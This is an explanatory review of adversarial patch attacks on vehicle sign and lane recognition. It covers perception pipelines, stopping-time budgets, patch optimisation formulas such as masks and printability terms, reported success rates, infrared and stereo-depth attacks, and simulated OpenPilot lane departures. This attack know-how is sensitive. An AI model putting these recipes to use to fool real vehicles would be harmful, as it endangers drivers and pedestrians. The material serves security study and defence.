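# Adversarial patches on road signs and markings, and how vehicles, operators and authorities can respond

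## How vehicles read signs and markings, and how long they have to react

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a recognition model give a wrong output. On a traffic sign or road surface, it can make a vehicle's camera software miss a sign, report one that isn't there, or follow a lane that doesn't exist. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on sign-reading software since at least 2017, and the software is now common in cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, and found that at least thirteen had windscreen cameras that read signs.

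A vehicle that misreads a sign or marking may still avoid an accident. There are several more steps between the camera and the brakes, sometimes other sensors and a map, and often a human driver. Any of these might correct the mistake in the few seconds available.

### From camera image to brakes

Traffic sign recognition is the camera function that detects and classifies road signs. It starts with a neural network, which searches a single frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label (such as "stop") and a confidence score. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe this general scheme in *SoK*, their review of 48 attack studies.

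A sign 200 m away can occupy as little as 10 by 10 pixels, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the same camera would show that sign about 40 pixels wide at 50 m, and much of the detail that distinguishes one sign from another becomes visible only late in the approach. Even without an attack, models have trouble with blurred and partly hidden signs, rare signs, and signs from regions missing from the training data, according to *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

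A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. It typically opens a track only after detecting an object in several consecutive frames, and drops the track only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists some of these settings. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, needs four frames to open a track and six misses to drop it. Autoware, another driving system, needs three and five, and one research tracker drops a track only after forty misses. At 20 frames a second, four frames take 0.2 s and forty take 2 s. A patch therefore has to work over several consecutive frames to create or erase a sign. Some production cars complicate this further by keeping a detected sign in memory until they have passed it (spatial memorisation).

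When the car is tracking a stop sign, the planning software calculates a speed profile that ends at the stop line, and the controller converts it into brake commands. Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the output of the one before it. No later module checks for the sign again, so a missed stop sign produces no error message and the car continues at cruising speed, although the planner still reacts to any crossing car or pedestrian that the perception software reports. Some newer designs merge several perception steps, and *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, 2025) surveys this approach under the name unified perception.

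Vehicles process lane markings in a similar way, estimating the lane from camera images and using that estimate to issue steering commands. They correct their steering continuously, so a false lane can begin to move the car almost at once.

### What lidar, radar and maps add

Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, which builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from reflected laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Both can detect a solid object ahead, but they cannot read a sign or marking by measuring distance. The word STOP, a speed figure or a painted arrow differs from its background in colour but lies at practically the same distance from the sensor, so the surface appears blank.

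Lidar records how strongly each point reflects, which gives some texture at short range. According to the sensor comparison in *Comparative study of 3D object detection frameworks based on LiDAR data* (2022), however, the points thin out with distance, and radar's resolution is too low for any fine texture. Lazar and colleagues' first design located signs in three dimensions, but beyond 100 m it had only a handful of lidar returns per sign, even after they combined several sweeps. They then switched to a design that relies mainly on the camera image, with lidar in support.

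Lidar provides evidence that a sign exists and measures how far away it is. Sign faces are retroreflective, which means they send light back towards its source, so they stand out in lidar data. *Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the usual division of labour, in which lidar finds the plate and the camera classifies it. Lazar and colleagues built a combined system that missed only 0.49% of signs across 221,068 test sequences, but this low miss rate does not measure resistance to patches. If a patch caused the camera to miss a sign while lidar still detected a reflective plate, the mismatch would be a reason for caution. The mismatch would not show whether the plate was a stop sign or a sign for a car park.

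The same limit applies to sensor fusion, or combining data from different sensors. Fusion can draw on two or three independent measurements of an obstacle, but only one of a sign's wording.

A stored map helps more, provided the sign is already in it. The robotaxi company Waymo records lane markings, stop signs and kerbs before it begins service in an area. In an Australian trial reported by iMOVE Australia (2020), cameras running adapted open-source software correctly detected about 40% of several common sign types, and false or miscategorised detections outnumbered the signs. Adding a map annotated with sign information raised accuracy to around 95% on a sample of the data, whereas lidar would have improved only a fraction of detections. The camera figure is old and current models are much better, but the map's advantage does not depend on the model's age, because a patch on a stop sign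 does not remove the sign from the map.

Waymo's vehicles also respond to temporary stop signs, which a map made in advance does not contain, so the software cannot dismiss a stop sign as fake just because it is unmapped. A map is therefore a good safeguard when the camera misses a permanent sign, but it offers little protection against a false sign that looks temporary.

### Patches, and things that resemble them

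The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes adversarial patch attacks as evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer, often while people still recognise what they are looking at. A hiding attack makes a real sign go undetected, while an appearing attack makes a vehicle detect a sign that is not there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), an early study of attacks on object detectors, uses both terms.

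The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model fully and can calculate how changes to an image affect its output, then search for a pattern that produces a wrong output. Carmakers generally keep their models secret, but an attacker without access can try a transfer attack, which means computing the pattern on a different model and using it on the target. This sometimes works because, as NIST notes, different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes. A white-box success in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a production car.

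Several other problems can look like patch attacks. Ordinary vandalism, such as spray paint across a sign, may also make a camera system fail, but it isn't computed to do so and tends to make the sign harder for people to read too. Covering a sign completely is not a patch attack either, and *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a paper on defences, excludes it from its threat model because even a human could not detect the object. A worn lane marking becomes gradually harder to read, but nobody designed it to cause a particular error. A well-made counterfeit stop sign fools both people and software, even though they read it correctly. A hack of the vehicle's computers changes the software or its data and can affect the car wherever it goes, whereas a patch leaves the software intact, stays in one place, and affects any passing vehicle that runs a susceptible model.

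Drivers can report a sign they cannot read, but they have less reason to report one that looks fine to them apart from a sticker.

A self-driving car must cope with missing and false signs whatever the cause. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes this point against the popular stop-sign scenario, noting that signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. That seems right, and it makes the subject less dramatic, but an attacker can choose which junction to target.

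### Who is there to catch the mistake

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the industry's standard vocabulary, sorting driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, in which the software does all the driving without human supervision, at least in some conditions, although at Level 3 somebody must be ready to take over on request. The scheme excludes automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only for a moment, and displays that only inform the driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, draws much the same line. It defines an automated vehicle as one that can drive itself, for at least part of a journey, with no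 individual controlling or monitoring it.

In a car with driver assistance, a misread sign may only put the wrong speed limit on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues list sign violations, speeding and unexpected emergency braking as possible results when the driver relies on the display or the car reacts to signs by itself. The driver can still see the real sign, but how much protection that offers depends on whether they are looking.

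An automated driving system has no human driver in the vehicle to catch a sign it misses. If a robotaxi misses a stop sign, it enters the junction unless its map or its view of other traffic gives it a reason to stop. Robotaxis usually have more sensors than human-driven cars. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units on its sixth-generation system, but according to Waymo (2026), that system uses its cameras to interpret road signs and the colours of traffic lights.

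A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, and according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they must drive at least as well as a competent human. That standard is demanding when it comes to patches, since a competent driver easily reads a stop sign with stickers on it. One of the legal instruments, a draft regulation, is still pending. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

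### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the moment a hazard can first be perceived and the last moment at which acting still avoids harm. For a stop sign it follows from the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/2a

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration, assumed constant. During the delay the car travels v·t at full speed. Braking to a stop then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels another v²/2a.

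A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) covers 7.8 m during a 0.5 s delay before braking. Comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes another 40.6 m, for a total of about 48 m. If the car can read a stop sign from 50 m, roughly the distance at which Wang, Xie and colleagues found production cars detecting untouched signs, that leaves about 0.1 s to spare. Hard braking at 7 m/s² reduces the total to about 25 m and leaves about 1.6 s. For comparison, Wang, Luo and colleagues used 3.4 m/s² as a safe deceleration and 6.0 m/s² as the maximum.

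Speed changes the picture quickly, because the braking term grows with its square. The same sign and the same delay give these figures:

| Speed | Distance at 3 m/s² | Time to spare | Distance at 7 m/s² | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 26 m | 2.1 s | 15 m | 3.2 s |
| 35 mph | 48 m | 0.1 s | 25 m | 1.6 s |
| 45 mph | 78 m | none (28 m too long) | 39 m | 0.5 s |

Reading distance matters just as much. Waymo (2020) said its cameras could identify stop signs more than 500 m away, which at 35 mph would leave almost half a minute before the car had to start braking, even at a comfortable rate. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed an untouched stop sign with a phone and ran the video through an older detector, YOLO v3, which found the sign in every frame at 15 to 20 m but in only about 80% of frames at 20 to 25 m. A car that depended on that detector at 35 mph would struggle to stop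 in time even without an attack.

Any extra check on a doubtful sign, including any defence against patches, has to fit into the spare time. At 20 frames a second, 0.1 s is two frames and 1.6 s is about thirty. Every tenth of a second spent checking brings the car another 1.6 m closer, so it then has to brake harder.

A hiding attack reduces the time left to react. If the software first detects the sign at 30 m instead of 50 m, comfortable braking is no longer enough and hard braking leaves a margin of about 0.3 s. At 20 m the car overshoots the line either way. In an appearing attack, the braking itself may cause the harm, so any useful response must come before the brakes engage. The stopping formula does not apply to a false lane. A car whose wheels are 0.8 m from the lane line and which drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s (illustrative figures) leaves its lane in 1.6 s at any forward speed.

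### Three clocks

Vehicles, operators and road authorities respond to a patch on very different timescales. A vehicle has from under a second to a few seconds, and its detector, tracker, map and brakes all have to act within that time, as does the driver if there is one. Operators take seconds to days. Staff at an operations centre may be able to advise a vehicle that still drives itself (remote assistance) fairly quickly, but a software change sent wirelessly (an over-the-air update) takes longer because somebody has to diagnose the fault and test the correction. The road authority, the public body responsible for a road and its signs, takes hours to days because it has to learn of the patch and then send someone to remove it.

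In the worked case, a car that does not brake passes the sign 3.2 s after the sign first becomes readable, which is too soon for a repair crew or a software update to arrive. Remote advice might arrive in time for a vehicle that reads signs from hundreds of metres away, but the vehicle would first have to request it, and a successful hiding attack leaves no detected sign to prompt a request. The first vehicle to encounter a patch can rely only on its onboard systems and its driver, if it has one. Operators and road authorities can then reduce the number of later vehicles that encounter the same patch.

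## Experiments with printed patches on sign-recognition models

Most of the published evidence on patches comes from experiments in which researchers compute a pattern, print it, film it, and run the footage through a sign-recognition model. These experiments end with the model's output, so they cover only the first step between the camera and the brakes. Success rates above 80% are common, and readers can easily mistake them for the chance that a car would run a stop sign.

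### How a patch is computed

A white-box attacker finds the pattern in small steps, changing each pixel slightly in whichever direction moves the model's scores towards a wrong answer, and repeating this until the model gives one. For a single image this means solving

minimise over δ: λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here x is the original image, δ the change to it, f the model, and y* the wrong label the attacker wants. The loss J is a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches y*. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how much that size counts. A larger λ gives a fainter pattern, which people are less likely to notice but which may not fool the model. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can choose a J that shrinks as the model becomes less confident in the right label.

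The result fits one photograph. A car sees the sign from a different distance and angle in every frame, and a printer and a camera both distort the colours along the way. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, extended the formula to deal with this. They called their method Robust Physical Perturbations:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

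E stands for an average over many images xᵢ of the same kind of sign. Some are photographs taken at various distances, angles and light levels, and others are photographs that software has cropped, brightened or distorted. Tᵢ fits the pattern to each image, so if the sign is rotated, the pattern rotates with it. A pattern that scores well on this average has to work under most of the conditions, even if a different pattern would do better under any one of them.

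M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to a chosen part of the sign. Without it, the calculation would also alter the background, which an attacker cannot repaint. The mask can also make the pattern less noticeable. Eykholt and colleagues shaped some of their masks to resemble graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from that colour to every printable colour, then adds up the products. A colour that the printer can match exactly is at distance zero from one of the printable colours, so its product is zero and it adds no penalty.

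Attacks on object detectors use the same approach with a different J. A hiding attack lowers the confidence score of the box around the real sign below the detector's reporting threshold. An appearing attack raises the score of a box where there is no sign. *Seeing isn't Believing* added a term to its hiding attack that rewards disturbance in the network's intermediate layers as well as in its final output, because disturbance in earlier layers should better survive a change of viewpoint. The term raised average success on one detector from 53% to 60% of frames.

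None of these formulas includes a tracker, a map or a braking system. They optimise the answer to individual images.

### Three generations of attack, 2017 to 2022

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers, models that identify a sign from a picture already cropped to it, and tried to make them mislabel a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They trained one on 17 common American signs, and it was 91% accurate on its test set. They trained the other on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and it was 95.7% accurate.

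The first test used photographs of the altered signs taken from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away. Against the first classifier, a printed poster of a subtly altered stop sign worked in all 15 positions. Stickers resembling abstract art also worked in all 15, and stickers resembling graffiti worked in 10. Against the second classifier, the art stickers worked in 12. The well-known "100%" success rate therefore comes from 15 photographs, and some of the successes were narrow. In one, the wrong label scored 0.37 and "stop" scored 0.31.

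The researchers then filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in 100% of the sampled frames. The art stickers succeeded in 84.8%, and in 87.5% against the second classifier. In all these tests, the researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign sat where the classifier expected it. With a partly random crop, the stickers made one classifier output the chosen speed limit in an average of 70% of cases, and a wrong answer of any kind in 90%. The corresponding figures for the other classifier were 60% and 100%.

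The cropping mattered a great deal. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested the altered signs on two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and the signs fooled neither. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and it does not place its box very accurately, so the pattern rarely lines up as it did in the hand-cropped images. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then extended the attack so that a detector ignored real stop signs or reported ones that did not exist.

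*Seeing isn't Believing* reports that the 2018 version of the attack had been tested only to about 9 m for hiding a sign from a detector and 3 m for making it detect an object that wasn't there. The hiding stickers transferred to a second detector only 18.9% of the time. A car that had detected the sign from further back would already be braking at 9 m.

*Seeing isn't Believing* extended the range to 25 m. It attacked YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, both trained on a general collection of everyday images, and used a real stop sign in the tests. The hiding attack worked best from far away and the appearing attack worked best up close, so both leave the car little time to respond. Hiding succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m but 70% at 10 to 15 m, because the detector gets better at finding the sign as it grows in the image. The appearing attack succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10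 m on a cloudy day.

One hiding attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 92.4% of frames indoors but 53% outdoors. Taking the sign off its pole raised the outdoor figure to 76.6%, which suggests that the detector uses the pole and the street as clues. Indoor tests on a bare sign therefore overstate how well the attack works on a mounted sign outdoors. In drive-by tests at 6 and 30 km/h, along a straight road and around a corner, hiding attacks succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames and appearing attacks in 63% to 81%.

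Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked a detector trained specifically on traffic signs, a version of YOLO v5 that recognised 50 classes. They added blur and lower resolution to the simulated conditions to imitate a camera in a moving car. Besides hiding and appearing attacks, they tried to make the detector mistake a 40 km/h sign for any other sign, and for a 60 km/h sign in particular. They filmed more than 1,000 clips by day and night, then drove past the signs at 20 to 30 km/h. They also tested the patches on four other detectors, using separate recordings taken from straight ahead.

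| Attack (% of frames) | YOLO v5, drive-by | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 96.5 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 71.0 | 97.6 |
| Appearing | 60.5 | 54.7 | 28.2 | 11.9 | 19.7 |
| 40 read as any other sign | 90.5 | 99.8 | 100 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 40 read as 60 | 92.9 | 58.6 | 46.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, an attack that worked in more than nine out of ten frames on the model it was computed for had no effect on CenterNet. Jia and colleagues explain that hiding a sign only requires destroying its features, while faking one requires imitating features that another network may represent differently. This is plausible, but hiding attacks don't always transfer better than appearing attacks. When *Seeing isn't Believing* tested its YOLO v3 patches on other detectors outdoors, hiding mostly succeeded in fewer than 20% of frames, while appearing succeeded in 47%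 to 56% on three of the four detectors. Hiding patches computed on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 58% to 78% of frames. How well an attack transfers seems to depend on the particular pair of models, which an attacker can't know when the target model is secret.

Jia and colleagues also drove a new 2021 car past two of their altered signs. The car recognised only speed limits and displayed them only after passing the sign. It did not display the correct limit for either altered sign. They report no success rate for this trial, and a display error is weak evidence about how the car might otherwise behave. Wang and colleagues later tried published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems and found that some worked every time on certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

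### What success per frame measures

Three papers calculate attack success rates differently, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. *Seeing isn't Believing* divides the number of frames in which the attack fools the detector by all the frames in the video. Eykholt and colleagues count only images in which the classifier reads the untouched sign correctly from the same position, so the model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. Jia and colleagues divide by all frames for hiding and appearing attacks, but only by correctly read frames for the two wrong-label attacks.

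A more serious problem is that the percentage of frames in which an attack succeeds does not show the order of those frames. For example, a car travelling at 30 km/h, the top speed in these drive-by tests, covers the last 25 m to a stop sign in 3 s, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second records 90 frames. With the same 0.5 s delay and braking rates as in the earlier example, the car needs about 16 m to stop comfortably and 9 m to stop hard. Suppose a hiding attack succeeds in 80% of the frames, so the model detects the sign in 18, and the tracker uses Apollo's settings, which require four detections in a row to open a track and six misses to drop it.

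If the 18 frames are scattered at random, the chance of four in a row anywhere in the approach is about one in ten, so the car will probably drive through without stopping. If they are the last 18, the tracker registers the sign when the car is less than 5 m away, which is too late to stop. If they are the first 18, the tracker registers the sign at about 24 m, which is early enough, but drops it at about 18 m because the detections have ceased. That is just before comfortable braking would have begun. A car with spatial memorisation would keep the sign in memory and stop. Wang and colleagues identify that design as one likely reason the attacks did so much worse on commercial systems.

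The same 80% could therefore mean a normal stop or a car that never brakes. In real footage, the successful frames are unlikely to be scattered at random, because success varies strongly with distance. *Seeing isn't Believing* partly addresses this by also reporting the success rate over the best run of 100 consecutive frames, about 3.3 s of video, recorded from more than 10 m away. Outdoors, all but one of its hiding designs exceeded 93% on YOLO v3 by that measure, even though the rate for a whole video was as low as 53%. An average can therefore conceal a long stretch in which the sign is almost completely hidden, but picking the best stretch afterwards favours the attacker.

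A low success rate per frame may understate the risk of appearing attacks, because a tracker needs only a short run of detections to start tracking a false sign. At the 60.5% rate that Jia and colleagues measured, a run of four would be almost certain within 90 frames if the detections were independent. Whether the car would then brake depends on its planner, its map and how long the false sign persists.

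A hiding attack's success rate also counts all frames equally, even though many are captured too late to affect whether the car stops before the line. In the 30 km/h example, more than a third of the frames fall within the last 9 m, when even hard braking cannot stop the car in time.

Finally, the model's output has no effect on the footage. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, a passenger filmed from the front of the car while someone else drove, and the researchers ran the detectors on the recording. A car that brakes for a false sign, or speeds up after misreading a speed limit, changes what its camera records next, and only a closed-loop test captures that effect.

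### Less visible patches and patches built to transfer

Older patches are visible to people and often fail on an unfamiliar model. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly addressed these two weaknesses, but it still relies largely on the same measures as earlier work.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the pattern to a thin band around the edge of the sign, whereas older patches tend to cover the numeral or arrow, where drivers look. One network traces the sign's outline and a second generates a pattern to fill the band. The objective combines the usual term for fooling the model with penalties for colours and textures that don't match the surroundings. The texture penalty takes full effect only once the colours are close, because people hardly notice fine texture when the colour is obviously wrong.

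On 265 digital images covering 53 kinds of sign, the attack's best success rates over 100 rounds of training ranged from 80.1% to 92.0% across four classifiers. The researchers then printed signs with patches computed against one classifier and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 m. The printed signs fooled that classifier in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%. All four classifiers read the unaltered prints correctly, so the patch seems to be responsible for the errors.

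The main limitation is the short test distances. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so 1.5 m corresponds to perhaps 5 m from a full-size one, and the attack's success was already falling with distance. A car 5 m from a stop sign has either begun braking or is too close to stop in time. The decision to brake has to start at about 50 m, where a thin band around a sign covers very few pixels. Ji and colleagues also judged how noticeable the patches were from image-similarity scores, which are a poor substitute for asking drivers.

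In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make patches that also fool detectors they were not computed on. They computed each patch on two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the weight of each as they went so that neither dominated. The idea is that a pattern that fools two differently built networks is more likely to exploit something a third one shares.

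The researchers measured the damage by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The result for SSD is the informative one, because SSD was the only detector in the main comparison not used to compute the patch. On one standard image collection, SSD scored between 52 and 57 with plain grey, white or random-noise patches, 37.5 with the best older patch and 32.1 with the new one. On a second collection the gap was smaller, with scores of 28.8 for the best older patch and 26.3 for the new one. When the researchers used both SSD and YOLOv5 to compute the patch, SSD's score fell to 21.0, so knowing the target detector still helped considerably.

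In these tests, the researchers placed a patch at the centre of each detected object and measured general object detection, not sign recognition. Zhu and colleagues also put printed patches in real scenes and describe high success, but they support this only with example pictures and give no rates. The digital results show a moderate improvement in transfer, which is too little to infer that a patch would work on an unknown production car.

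Other researchers make the pattern invisible to people by using near-infrared light, which camera sensors detect but human eyes do not. Many car cameras have no filter to block this light because a filter would reduce their performance in the dark. At a security conference in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues presented *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, in which they cast a computed pattern of infrared light onto a sign. This is not strictly a patch, since nothing is attached to the sign, but the calculation is similar. It requires only the scores that the model returns for trial images, not access to the model's internals.

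With a stationary camera, all ten computed patterns worked in every indoor scenario, and eight to ten worked in each outdoor scenario. In drive-by tests that began 30 m away, the attack succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.4% to 98.0% at 30 km/h. The model classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 84.5% of frames at 30 km/h. Patterns computed on one classifier worked on another in 56% to 77% of digital tests, and patterns computed to hide signs from one of two detectors also hid them from the other about 93% of the time.

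Daylight is the main limit on these attacks. In simulations with the German sign classifier, the success rate for making a stop sign read as a speed limit fell from 76.4% in near darkness to 15.1% at 4,000 lux and 1.3% at 5,000 lux. Full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux. Attempts to hide the sign still succeeded 56% and 85% of the time on the two detectors at 5,000 lux. The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, similar to a well-lit interior or a heavily overcast day, so their high success rates do not apply on a sunny afternoon.

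Zimmer and colleagues reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two makers of camera sensors. An infrared attack would be especially hard for road authorities to deal with, because passing drivers see an ordinary sign and have nothing to report, and inspectors find nothing to remove once the light is off. Protection therefore has to come from the vehicle or its manufacturer.

### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

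In September 2026 a different weakness came to light, in how some vehicles judge distance. Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, and the distance follows from

Z = f·B/d

where Z is the distance to the point, f the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B the spacing between them, and d the shift in pixels. Nearby objects shift a lot and distant ones very little. The calculation depends on matching the right points. On a striped surface, one stripe looks much like the next, and if the software pairs a stripe in the left image with its neighbour in the right one, d is wrong and so is Z. An error that doubles d halves the apparent distance.

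According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this fault across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The automated vehicle's perception system measured part of the patterned vehicle as closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern did not have to fill the scene and could also make an obstacle seem further away. The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates, so it does not show how often the effect would occur on a road.

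Earlier attacks on stereo depth estimation used patterns computed against particular models. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that repeating a computed texture misled depth models in digital images but worked poorly once printed, so they had to change the design for physical patches. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered whole objects with a computed texture that blended them into the background. In a full driving software stack, this led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning. The Florida result is more worrying in one respect, because it needs no computed pattern. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident.

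A vehicle with lidar or radar can check for this error in an obstacle's position before it brakes, because neither sensor depends on matching points between two images. A vehicle that relies on stereo cameras alone has to correct the error in its depth software. Rampazzi's team proposes changing how the software handles repeated patterns instead of training it on more examples of them.

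## Simulated drives and model-car trials with road patches and printed instructions

In a closed-loop test, a car's reaction to a wrong output changes what its camera captures next. Recorded video cannot show this effect, so the test usually connects the driving software to a simulator that moves a virtual car and draws the next camera image.

Feedback between a car's movement and what its camera sees can cancel an error or amplify it. A car that misses a stop sign in some frames keeps getting closer to it, so the sign looks larger and becomes easier to detect. A car that steers slightly towards a false lane sees the road from a new position, where the same pattern may push it further off course. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an example of each to argue for closed-loop tests on real hardware. In one study, road patches moved a car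 out of its lane before a driver could react. In the other, attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail had no effect on the drive.

### How a pattern on the road bends the steering path

Lane centring is a driver assistance function that steers the car along the middle of its lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, and a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a curve through each set of points and plots a path midway between the two curves. A controller calculates the steering angle that will keep the car on that path. Many of these networks also use information from earlier frames, because lane lines change little from one frame to the next.

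A pattern on the road surface shifts the points that the network marks, which bends the fitted curves and the path midway between them. A single bad frame has almost no effect because the car limits how quickly the steering angle can change. In the system that Sato and colleagues tested, the limit was 0.25° every hundredth of a second, or 1.25° per camera frame. Even if the software commanded a 90° turn, a car at 45 mph would move sideways by no more than 0.3 mm before the next frame arrived.

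If the error persists, the drift builds up quickly. When the steering angle increases at a constant rate, the sideways movement y after t seconds is approximately

y = v²·k·t³/6

where v is the car's speed and k is the rate at which the curvature of its path increases. The curvature grows in proportion to t, the change of heading in proportion to t², and the sideways movement in proportion to t³. Take the same steering limit, a steering wheel that turns 15° for each degree at the road wheels, and 2.7 m between the axles (the last two are typical figures). A car at 45 mph then moves 9 cm sideways in the first half-second and 73 cm in the first full second. The limit therefore delays the departure from the lane by less than a second.

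### Road patches against a driver assistance system

Sato and colleagues attacked the lane centring in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system from Comma.ai that owners can add to many cars. They made their patches look like dirty road repairs. They computed each patch over a whole drive, whereas researchers usually compute sign patches over a collection of separate pictures. To do this, they took a recording of normal driving, estimated where the wrongly steered car would be at each frame, and shifted and rotated the recorded images to match.

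The recordings were 40 ten-second clips from California, half on highways and half on local roads. The researchers tried to push the car both left and right in each clip, at the road's speed limit, which gave 80 scenarios. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the car out of its lane within 2.5 s, the average time they assumed a driver needs to react to a road hazard. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios, depending on how faint the pattern was. Successful attacks took about 0.9 s on average, compared with 1.6 s in the earlier illustration of a drifting car.

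The attack succeeded far more often when the method allowed for the car's own motion. At the largest patch size tested, the full method succeeded in 100% of scenarios, compared with 50% for a patch computed on single frames. At the smallest size, the rates were 66% and 0%.

A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel it turn and resist sooner than the 2.5 s reaction time used for comparison, but would have to do so in under a second to stay in the lane. A slower driver could still avoid a collision if the next lane were empty. Drivers might also take over when they first see the patch, but when Sato and colleagues asked 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would do so before the patch had any effect, even with the most visible pattern.

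The researchers then ran OpenPilot in LGSVL, a driving simulator, with a concrete barrier beside a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. The car hit the barrier or the truck from all 18 starting positions, in ten runs from each. To check that a printed patch would work through a real lens, they built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at it from a fixed position. With the patch, the steering command was 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had predicted. Without it, the command was 0.9° to the right.

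They also used a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry, at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage. They fed lane errors from the simulator directly into the software, rather than putting a patch on the road, and placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the errors and in none of the ten runs without them. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane detection. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the runs, on average 0.46 s before impact, and the car's automatic emergency braking never engaged. The car's other safety functions therefore did not make up for failed lane detection in these runs, which did not test whether a patch on a real road would cause that failure.

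In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of OpenPilot in MetaDrive, a closed-loop simulator. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, with a simulated driver who normally reacted after 2.5 s. Chen and colleagues simulated the patches' effects by altering the model's output by amounts taken from earlier attack studies, rather than drawing patches in the scene. They also switched the various safety functions on and off.

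Steering attacks remained difficult to stop, although highly alert drivers prevented notably more accidents. Emergency braking worked much better when it used its own sensor instead of depending on the attacked camera model. It acts on the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so it may have nothing to measure when a car drifts out of its lane. Chen and colleagues found that it could still prevent some sideways accidents. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that halving the speed cuts the drift in a given time to a quarter.

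### False lanes and missing turns

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports an earlier experiment with a production car, in which stickers on the road led a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver assistance system, into the oncoming lane.

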